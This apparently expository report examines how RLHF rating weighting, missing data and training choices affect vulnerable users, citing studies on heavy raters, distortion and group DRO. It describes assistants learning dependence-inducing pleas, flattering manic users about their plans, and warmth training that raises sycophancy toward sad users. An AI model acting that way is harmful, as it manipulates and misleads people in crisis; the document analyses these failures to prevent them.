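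Companies could learn about dangerous replies from past conversations. Clinicians could grade the replies without seeing the users' ratings, and analysts could then compare the ratings of good and bad replies among users who showed similar signs of crisis in the same month. Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, so companies would also need to ask a random sample of them for a rating.

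## How much weight heavy users get in training

Among the people who do rate replies, a few may leave hundreds of ratings while most leave one or two, so a developer has to decide whether to count ratings or people. Suppose each rating is a choice between two replies, and user *i* makes *n*ᵢ of them. Let ℓᵢⱼ be the preference model's loss on that user's *j*th choice, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply the user chose. With *U* users and *N* ratings in total, per-rating weighting minimizes

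$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\ell_{ij}=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bar\ell_i$$

and per-user weighting minimizes

$$\frac{1}{U}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}\ell_{ij}=\sum_i \frac{1}{U}\,\bar\ell_i$$

where the barred ℓᵢ is user *i*'s average loss. The only difference is the weight on each person, which is proportional to their number of ratings in the first formula and equal for everyone in the second. Subtracting one from the other leaves the covariance between people's number of ratings and their average loss, divided by the mean number of ratings. The choice therefore makes no difference if how much people rate has nothing to do with what they prefer.

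Standard preference-model training uses per-rating weighting, which counts every rating equally and so gives more weight to people who rate more. Suppose 10 users give 500 ratings each and 990 users give 2 each. The 10 heavy raters supply 5,000 of the 6,980 ratings, so 1% of people have 72% of the weight. Each heavy rater counts as much as 250 of the others. If people differ a lot, an average with these weights is about as reliable as an equally weighted average over 19 people.

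### How concentrated use is

Public data show that use is very uneven. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access through a website in return for sharing their chats. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for fiction, including role-play and erotica, in more than 500,000 of its English conversations and found it in 34%. But 2% of users had produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. When they counted one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

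However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat greatly overrepresents power users. The dataset identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so the researchers removed addresses that looked like shared networks. These made up 0.2% of addresses but 21% of conversations. Some were probably universities or offices rather than individual heavy users.

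The Copilot data identify users more reliably, through logins and cookies. The number of days people used Copilot roughly followed a power law, with many occasional users and a long tail of frequent ones. From early on, frequent users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals over six months. Heavy users therefore differ from light users in more than practice, and their ratings are a poor guide to what light users will want later.

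Companion apps may be even more lopsided. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) gives the lengths of 531,044 conversations on the Chai platform on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000, so the longest 0.1% must contain at least about as many messages as the shortest half combined. Such long conversations made the average length unstable, so the Chai team averaged only conversations of at most 100 messages. This stabilized the average, but a user whose chat grew from 90 messages to 5,000 would have dropped out of it.

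These figures measure use rather than ratings, and no large developer seems to have published how many ratings each user gives. The weighting may matter less with paid annotators, because a developer can control their workloads. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates one measure of annotators' behaviour both per comparison and per annotator, and the two results differ by less than one point in every category.

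### Heavy users in A/B tests

Heavy users also have extra influence when a company tests a new version, even if the analysis counts every participant once. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half the days. A one-day test would include all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so daily visitors would make up two-thirds of the sample instead of half.

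A person who visits on any given day with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of appearing in a *k*-day test. Someone who opens an assistant about once a month has a 21% chance of being in a one-week test and a 38% chance of being in a two-week one. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*, so doubling the test's length only halves it.

One proposed correction compares the full result with the results of leaving out each day in turn. This shows how fast the estimate changes with the length of the test, which makes it possible to extrapolate. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the usual estimate was 0.022 too high on average and the corrected one was 0.002 too low. When the simulated users also responded more strongly to the new version at first, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013.

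The quantity this correction estimates still gives frequent visitors more weight, because it counts the effect on each person only on the days they visit. The method also assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. A warmer assistant might well do so by bringing isolated users back every day. More of them would then appear in the group with the new version than in the other group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether the average number of active days is the same in both groups. For an AI assistant, a rise in that number would also be worth investigating as a possible sign of dependence.

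### Why neither weighting is simply safer

Per-user weighting can also hide harm, even though it seems the obvious remedy. Suppose an assistant can end its replies with a plea such as "Don't go yet, I'll miss you", and that these pleas make the 10 heavy raters in the example more dependent on it. The heavy raters might like the pleas and choose them in 80% of comparisons, while everyone else chooses them in 40%. Or they might resent the pleas after months of use and choose them in only 10% of comparisons, while the others find them charming and choose them in 55%. Training favours the pleas if their weighted share of choices is above 50%.

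| Weighting | Heavy raters' share of the weight | Share for the pleas if heavy raters like them | Share for the pleas if heavy raters resent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per rating | 72% | 69% | 23% |
| Square root of the number of ratings | 14% | 46% | 49% |
| At most 20 ratings per person | 9% | 44% | 51% |
| Per user | 1% | 40% | 55% |

If the heavy raters like the pleas, per-rating weighting means that dependent users' approval trains the assistant to keep them dependent. If they resent the pleas, per-user weighting gives very little weight to complaints from the people with the most experience of the harm. The developer can't tell from the number of ratings alone which is true.

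Later training can magnify the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point about errors in combining people's choices generally. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the 69% share in the table would multiply the odds of a plea by about 2,500, while the 40% share would divide them by about 49.

The two middle rows are compromises. With square-root weighting, each person's total weight is √*n*ᵢ, so a heavy rater counts as much as 16 light ones instead of 250. With a cap of 20, a heavy rater counts as much as 10 light ones. The developer could apply the cap by keeping 20 of a person's ratings at random, but giving each of the 500 ratings a weight of 20/500 would waste less information. Both schemes limit the damage from automated accounts. Square-root weighting happens to reject the pleas in both situations, but only narrowly in the second, where slightly different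 numbers would reverse the result.

All of these schemes except per-rating weighting require the developer to know which ratings come from the same person. Under per-user weighting, someone with three accounts counts three times, and a family sharing one account counts once.

Another approach would choose weights by their effect on people's welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses the effect of slightly increasing the weight of one source of training data, such as one person's answer to one question. At the ordinary RLHF solution, the effects on total welfare average out to zero, but extra weight would raise welfare for some sources and lower it for others. Under the best possible weighting, each of these effects would be zero. This gives no reason to expect that weighting all ratings equally, or all people equally, is best. But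 finding better weights requires some measure of welfare besides the ratings, and because the theorem is about maximizing total welfare, it offers no special protection for a small group.

### When one preference model has to serve people who disagree

Weighting matters most when the preference model cannot distinguish between groups of users and so cannot learn each group's preferences separately. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the preference model. A rater's income, illness or reason for asking can be hidden context.

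One published example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. These students prefer replies that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. That slightly improves the replies for most students, but poorer ones may never learn how they could afford college.

The same thing can happen with a dangerous reply. Suppose that 95% of people who send a certain message gain 1 point of wellbeing from an enthusiastic reply compared with a cautious one, while 5% lose 60 points. The enthusiastic reply lowers average wellbeing by 2.05 points. Yet it wins 95% of the comparisons, even if everyone it harms recognises the danger and votes against it, and the preference model scores it 2.9 higher. The votes would be the same if the 5% lost only 0.01 points.

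When there are more than two possible replies, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard preference model ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. If *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share of choices that reply *a* wins against reply *b*, and *A* is the set of possible replies, the count is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

This is *a*'s average win rate against all the replies, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the model can give any reply any score, and that every pair is compared equally often.

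Under this rule, the ranking of two replies can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people like an enthusiastic reply best, then a balanced one, then a refusal. The other 40% like the balanced reply best, then the refusal, then the enthusiastic one. If the developer compares only the first two replies, the enthusiastic reply wins 60% to 40%. If the developer also includes the refusal, the enthusiastic reply wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and the balanced reply wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the refusal. The balanced reply then ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding the refusal protects the minority here, but adding a different reply could just as easily have helped the enthusiastic one.

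A reply's Borda count can also be written as its percentile rank among all the replies, calculated separately for each person and then averaged. A reply can rank last for someone whether it ruins them or mildly annoys them, so the count doesn't reflect severity. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which the ranking matches average benefit. The main one is that people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every reply. That is plausible for ordinary differences in taste, but not for a reply that is harmless to most people and disastrous for a few.

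If people always choose the reply that benefits them more, no method can always recover the average benefit from their comparisons, because populations with very different stakes can make the same choices. Asking people how much better one reply is would supply some of the missing information, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

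They propose having the preference model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range indicates disagreement, and a cautious developer can train on the low end. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. An ordinary preference model scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new model initially did so for 32.1%, but using the bottom 1% of its predicted range cut this to 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

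The test measured which replies the preference models scored higher, not what an assistant trained on them would write, and it involved tricked chatbots rather than vulnerable users. The method also depends on disagreement in the data, so it could help if the 5% vote against the enthusiastic reply, but not if they like it as much as everyone else does.

### How much welfare is lost by learning from comparisons

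If comparisons don't show how much people care, training on them might give poor results even by the utilitarian's standard. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss as "distortion", the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit from the trained assistant. A distortion of 2 means people get, on average, half the benefit they could have had.

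In their model, each reply is worth between 0 and 1 to each user. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reply's score equal to its value to that user multiplied by a number κ. This number, which the literature usually writes as β, measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. When κ is low, people choose the better reply only slightly more often than the other unless the difference is large, so the frequency of their choices reveals how much is at stake. When κ is high, even a tiny difference decides the vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

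$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

which is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5.0 for κ = 10. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of scoring replies, it looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. RLHF did much worse in their analysis. Once they limited how far the assistant could move from its starting model, its distortion could grow exponentially with κ.

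*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces that exponential growth to a mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the starting model tends to write. If the two sets match, the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores before training the assistant grows only in proportion to κ, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. If they don't match, the distortion is roughly proportional to κ*B*, where *B* is a limit on the logarithm of how much more or less common a reply is in one set than in the other. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of replies from the model it is about to train.

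These results make RLHF look better as a way of maximizing average benefit, but they do not address tail harm. Suppose the best possible assistant gives every user a benefit of 0.7, and the trained one gives 99.9% of users 0.7 and the rest 0. The distortion is 1.001, where 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues also assume that every user makes the same number of comparisons, so their model has no heavy raters, and weighting by rating is the same as weighting by user. Both analyses allow unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, which leaves out habits that carry over from one conversation to another.

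Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extended the guarantee to groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026). Their method learns replies that vary with the groups a user belongs to. As data accumulate, its distortion within every group approaches the same limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, and the limit on change from the starting model allows the assistant to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The groups may overlap, but the developer has to specify them in advance and know which users belong to each one, both in training and in use. The method also takes one comparison from each user, assumes each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and keeps the replies for every group within the same distance of the starting model.

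The error for each group shrinks as its members provide more comparisons, so small groups need a lot of data. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a group of that size is one of six, and a single prompt has four possible replies, the formula from Brodkey and colleagues requires close to 300 million comparisons under the constraint they used in their experiments. That number guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no permitted mix of replies would beat the learned one by more than 10 percentage points within that group. This is a worst-case bound, and the method may need far fewer comparisons in practice.

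Their experiments used only a few thousand people. In one, the researchers simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and looked at six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 with coffees served at random. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group further from its best option than no training at all. In a second experiment, a language model played people who rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with Nash learning, and 1.74 with random answers. The researchers chose the groups partly for their distinctive preferences, and no one was at risk in either experiment.

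All three analyses assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. That assumption is reasonable when someone is choosing a coffee, but a gameable user in a crisis may reliably choose the more harmful reply. Suppose Brodkey and colleagues' method had a group for people with signs of mania, and most of them preferred to hear that their plans were brilliant. The assistant would learn to tell them so. Giving that group's preferences more protection would then harm its members more, unless the developer replaced their choices with another measure of their wellbeing.

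## Users missing from the training data

A developer can weight only the ratings it has. Vulnerable users may be missing from the data because they never rate a reply, because they stopped using the assistant after it harmed them, or because the developer removed their conversations before training. Statistical corrections can partly make up for missing ratings, but they help much less with users who have left and not at all with conversations the developer has deleted.

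### People who do not rate

Suppose an assistant has 300,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 300, are with someone in crisis. Users rate 1% of ordinary conversations, but people in crisis rate 0.1% of theirs. The developer gets 2,990 ratings from ordinary conversations and one from a crisis, so crises make up about 1 in 3,000 of the rated conversations. A training set of 33,000 rated conversations would include about 11 crises, instead of the 110 it would include if people in crisis rated as often as other users.

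The one-tenth figure is invented for illustration, and the real bias could be in the opposite direction. Sharma and colleagues caution that the Claude conversations people choose to rate may over-represent problematic ones. If people in crisis rated their conversations twice as often as everyone else, crises would make up about 1 in 150 rated conversations.

The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting. For each conversation, the developer uses the features *x* that it can observe, such as the topic and the user's past activity, to estimate the probability *e*(*x*) that the user will leave a rating. It then divides the loss on each rating by that probability:

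$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,\ell_i}{e(x_i)}$$

Here *N* counts all conversations, *R*ᵢ is 1 if the user rated conversation *i* and 0 if not, and ℓᵢ is the preference model's loss on that rating. A conversation with a 1% chance of a rating counts 100 times if it gets one and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. In the example, the weights restore the right proportions:

| | Conversations | Share rated | Ratings | Weight of each | Weighted total |
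|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 299,000 | 1% | 2,990 | 100 | 299,000 |
| Crisis | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The method works only if everyone has some chance of leaving a rating. Suppose that 100 of the crisis conversations are with people who rate 1% of the time, and 900 are with people who never rate. The average rate is still 0.1%, so the developer expects one rating and gives it a weight of 1,000. If that rating came from a manic, delighted user, and the other 900 were too frightened or exhausted to rate, the correction counts one manic user's approval 1,000 times. Identifying the people who never rate would not help, because their weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined.

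Collecting more ratings in the same way would not show whether the users who leave no rating approved. If users rated only 10% of crisis conversations and every rating were a thumbs-up, the approval rate across all crisis conversations could still be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Asking randomly chosen users for a rating would add ratings from people who answer only when asked, but others would still close the window without answering.

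Weighting also fails if the reply affects whether people rate it. Suppose many users send much the same message, and half are pleased with the answer while half are dismayed. If 2% of the pleased users leave a rating but only 0.5% of the dismayed ones do, approval will appear to be 80% instead of 50%. The developer couldn't detect this error from information available before the reply.

### People who leave

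Someone who stops using an assistant because it harmed them disappears from all its later data. Suppose an update badly harms 100 of 1,000 vulnerable users, and 80 of those 100 leave within a month while everyone else stays. A survey of the remaining 920 would find 20 people harmed, or 2.2% instead of 10%.

When harmed users leave, their earlier ratings stay in the data. If someone gives an exciting plan a thumbs-up on Monday, loses their savings to it on Friday and never returns, the developer has only the positive rating. Giving extra weight to similar users who stayed does not solve this, because two people with identical records may have had different outcomes after their last message.

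A user's departure doesn't prove that the assistant harmed them. A lonely person may stop using a companion app because they have made friends, or because a rival app is cheaper. A developer that trained the app to retain users would count the person who made friends as a failure and one who stayed dependent as a success. The developer would learn more by asking new users for permission to contact them later, then following up with a random sample of those who leave, though some of the people worst affected would still not answer.

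### What the companies train on

All four large developers considered here may train on at least some consumer chats, but they differ in what users have to do to prevent it. ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company may use chats if the user allows it. Google trains on chats with its Gemini assistant while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. A March 2026 update to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) clarified that the company may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta allowed only users in Brazil and Europe to opt out, although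 it promised not to use deleted chats for future training.

People who opt out of training enter the training data mainly through the conversations they rate. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out rates a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also lists feedback as a separate reason for using a chat, and according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years. If Keep Activity is off, feedback to Google can include the last 24 hours of the person's chats. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up only once, during a manic episode, that conversation may be the only one the developer ever trains on from them.

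Private modes create another gap in the training data. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and Google does not unless the user sends feedback on them. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude. A person who wants to discuss suicidal thoughts or a violent partner has an obvious reason to choose a private mode.

The companies describe how they handle sensitive content only in general terms. Anthropic says it will filter or obfuscate sensitive data with tools developed from its privacy research. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filters that reduce personal information, and Meta lists de-identification, the removal of low-quality content, and privacy and safety safeguards. Google disconnects chats from people's accounts before outside reviewers see them. It also warns users not to enter confidential information, and OpenAI's *Data usage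 for consumer services FAQ* gives similar advice. None of these descriptions includes a rule about suicide or psychosis, and no company seems to have published how many such conversations remain after filtering. The number depends on what the filters remove. A crisis is still visible in the data if only the user's name is deleted, but a dangerous reply may look harmless without the health details.

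Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. A flagged conversation could therefore help train a detector even if the user has not allowed Anthropic to train Claude on it.

For minors, the rules depend on age and on the company:

- Google does not offer Keep Activity to children under 13, and Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link* reports its promise not to train on their data. In March 2025, Google had the equivalent setting on by default for adults, while under-18s could choose to turn it on.
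- OpenAI lets a parent with a linked account decide whether it may train on a teenager's conversations.
- Meta does not train on public data from the accounts of under-18s in the EU. That covers public posts, not messages to its assistant, and Meta's *Parents guide to generative AI* warns that an AI product may use what a teenager enters to improve itself.
- Anthropic's training policy has no separate rule for minors, and its terms have long required Claude's users to be adults.

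All of these protections fail if the company does not know the user's age.

### Privacy law

European law gives developers a strong reason to leave conversations about health out of training data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. OpenAI and Google cite "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training. That basis can justify using ordinary personal data under Article 6, but it is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. Lawyers disagree about how strictly the prohibition applies to health details that appear incidentally in a huge dataset, so filtering them out is the cautious response. A thorough filter would remove a message from someone who hasn't slept for six days and hears the radio talking to him, because the message is plainly about his health.

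In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. When the Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025, it said that disclosing a child's information to another company to train AI is not integral to a service and needs separate consent. It is easier for a developer to leave these accounts out of training. The rule doesn't protect teenagers, so it would not have covered Adam Raine, who was 16.

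### Whether to exclude crisis conversations

The simplest argument for excluding these conversations from training is lack of consent. Someone in a manic episode who never changed the default data-sharing setting has not made a considered choice to share their messages, and may be mortified by them a month later. Opting out of OpenAI's training at that point would affect only new conversations. The messages may also describe a partner or child who never agreed to share that information.

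Training on users' chats could also expose the people who wrote them. Someone with an unusual history may be identifiable even after their name is removed, and models can occasionally reproduce rare passages from their training data. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, the company keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

Excluding vulnerable users from the training data would also remove their praise for harmful replies. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, such praise taught the model to target gameable users. But the filter would have to be thorough, because the model learned from borderline conversations that a judge let through.

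The same filter also deletes complaints. Claude users who regretted acting on its guidance gave fewer thumbs-ups than average, and ratings like theirs are among the few signs that a reply went wrong. Deleting only the praise could backfire too, because a manic user may well give a thumbs-down to a reply that urged him to sleep, and training on complaints alone would then teach the assistant to stop urging it.

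People in crisis can still use an assistant whose training data excludes them. If the training prompts include no crises, training never scores the assistant's replies to people in crisis. How it responds to them then depends on its earlier training and on whatever habits carry over from conversations with other users.

I would separate the conversation from the rating.

A developer could discard the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, keep the user's messages as prompts, and have clinicians judge the assistant's replies. Training would then cover crises without rewarding replies just because people in crisis like them. The objections about consent and privacy would remain, so the developer would need explicit permission, preferably from people who have since recovered.

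### Warmth training and sad users

The best evidence on how habits carry over comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers began with a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. After removing sexual and otherwise unsuitable material, they sampled equally from six categories, including factual, technical and advice requests, which left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while preserving its meaning and accuracy. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations.

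They tested each model before and after this training on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question:

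| Added to the question | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the result for emotion came mainly from sadness. When users expressed an emotion and also stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals'.

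Fine-tuning in general does not explain the rise in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Standing instructions to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

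Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Averages would also hide the extra errors for sad users. If 1 message in 300 expressed sadness, those errors would raise the overall error rate by only 0.015 points.

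The study shows that a style change learned from ordinary conversations can do more damage when the user is sad. But it did not compare training with and without crisis conversations, and a trivia question with a sad sentence attached is very different from a suicidal crisis. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers use more sophisticated training, and that real messages may rarely combine emotion with a factual question.

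They consider their method conservative in another respect, because companion apps may train on conversations far more intimate than theirs. This complicates the argument against exclusion, since adding crisis conversations helps only if the replies are good. If the replies were warm and too agreeable, including them could make an assistant worse in a crisis.

### Substitutes for real crisis conversations

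Clinicians can write good replies from scratch. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, though they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. Expert examples do not depend on a distressed user's approval, and the developer can include as many as it wants. If a set of 30,000 prompts contained 100 crises, adding 900 written by clinicians would raise their share from 0.3% to 3.2%. But these examples can be unrealistic. A clinician inventing a patient will probably write a few clear messages, whereas a real delusion may develop over hundreds of confused ones.

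Simulated users are cheaper and can carry on long conversations, and a bad reply harms nobody. OpenAI already uses synthetic data where real data is "sparse or imbalanced". Data on crises fits that description, although OpenAI does not say that it uses synthetic data for them. But whoever writes the instructions for a simulated user largely decides what that user will reward, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The language model playing the user may also have learned little from real crises, in which case the assistant would be trained on conversations with little basis in real ones. Sharma and colleagues say that their synthetic prompts were not representative of realistic use.

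Donated transcripts contain what people really wrote, and donors can give consent once they are well. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied average about 20,600 messages per person, but they come from only 19 people. People who still believe their delusions are unlikely to donate, and those who have died cannot. Clinicians would also have to replace the chatbot's replies, which are often the kind a model should learn to avoid. Pairing real messages with expert replies seems the most promising approach, but the user's next message would still respond to the original reply, so each corrected example is reliable for only one turn.

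A developer could also keep sensitive conversations out of training and use them only for testing. This would show how a new model responds to real crises without teaching it to please the people in them. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations, which would include about 5,000 with severe vulnerability at a rate of 1 in 300. If a new model gave no dangerous replies in those 5,000, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,700 on its rate of dangerous replies in such conversations.

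Testing still requires a legal basis, because storing health data counts as processing under the GDPR. Old conversations may also be a skewed sample. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used rated ones to study changes over time. People who never rate conversations can therefore be missing from the historical record too. A developer that repeatedly picks whichever version scores best on the same crises gradually fits the assistant to the test. It would need to hold some conversations back for a final check, and use examples from clinicians or donors to correct any problems the tests found.

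## Training for the worst-off group

If crisis conversations are added to the training data and make up 3% of it, the ordinary objective gives them only 3% of the weight. A developer could instead judge each version of the assistant by how well it serves the group of users it serves worst. This applies the maximin view to groups, and the usual way to train for it is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO).

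### The objective and its algorithm

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a set of plausible data distributions instead of for the observed average. The set can be very broad. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, allow any distribution within a given distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that broad sets can make a model prepare for implausible cases. In group DRO, the developer divides the data into groups in advance, and the set contains every possible mixture of those groups. No mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst group in it, so the objective is

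$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts and *L*_g is the model's average loss on group *g*. The size of a group does not appear in the objective.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, *q*_g, and alternates between updating the weights and updating the model:

1. Measure the model's current loss on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by *e* to the power of η*L*_g, which favours groups with high loss, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
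3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Start again with the new model and the new weights.

Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, write the two updates as

$$q_g^{(t+1)}\propto q_g^{(t)}\,e^{\eta L_g(\theta^{(t)})},\qquad \theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\sum_g q_g^{(t+1)}L_g(\theta^{(t)})$$

where η and α control the size of each change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.5. After one round, the second group has 62% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, it would have 92% after five rounds. In practice the model improves on that group as its weight grows, and the weights stop moving once the two losses are equal.

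Sagawa and colleagues tested this on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. In one, a model had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that mostly showed waterbirds against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In another, it had to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction. The groups were combinations of the right answer and the misleading feature. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets:

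| Task | Ordinary training | Equal fixed weight for every group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentences | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed weights did nearly as well on the photographs but failed on the sentences, probably because they overemphasized a rare group that was not the hardest to learn. Group DRO avoids this by setting the weights according to each group's current loss. It took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

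### The price of robustness

The drop in average accuracy is an example of the price of robustness, the average benefit a developer gives up to protect the worst-off group. Suppose 98% of an assistant's users belong to one group and 2% to another. Assistant X raises wellbeing by 1 point for each member of the large group and lowers it by 4 points for each member of the small group. Assistant Y raises it by 0.7 points in the large group and 0.2 in the small group. X has the higher mean, 0.90 compared with 0.69, but a developer using the worst-group objective would choose Y because the small group gains under Y and loses under X. Choosing Y lowers the mean by 0.21 points.

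Protecting the small group lowers the mean here because neither assistant can adapt its replies to the group. A model that could tell the groups apart could answer the large group as X does and the small group as Y does, giving them +1 and +0.2 respectively. Its mean would be 0.984, higher than X's, so training on either objective would select it, and protecting the small group would no longer lower the mean.

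A real assistant would have to infer the group from what people write, and it would make mistakes. Suppose it gives Y's replies to everyone it flags as belonging to the small group and X's replies to everyone else:

| Assistant | Large group | Small group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | +1.00 | −4.00 | 0.90 |
| Y for everyone | +0.70 | +0.20 | 0.69 |
| Flags 90% of the small group and 5% of the large one | +0.99 | −0.22 | 0.96 |
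| Flags 99% of the small group and 30% of the large one | +0.91 | +0.16 | 0.89 |
| Flags exactly the right people | +1.00 | +0.20 | 0.98 |

Even the cruder of the two imperfect detectors, which wrongly flags 30% of ordinary users, raises the small group's average almost to its level with Y and barely lowers the mean compared with X. But with the 90% detector, one in ten members of the small group still gets −4, which the group's average doesn't show. These are likely to be the people whose messages show the fewest signs of trouble.

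### Worst-group methods for preferences

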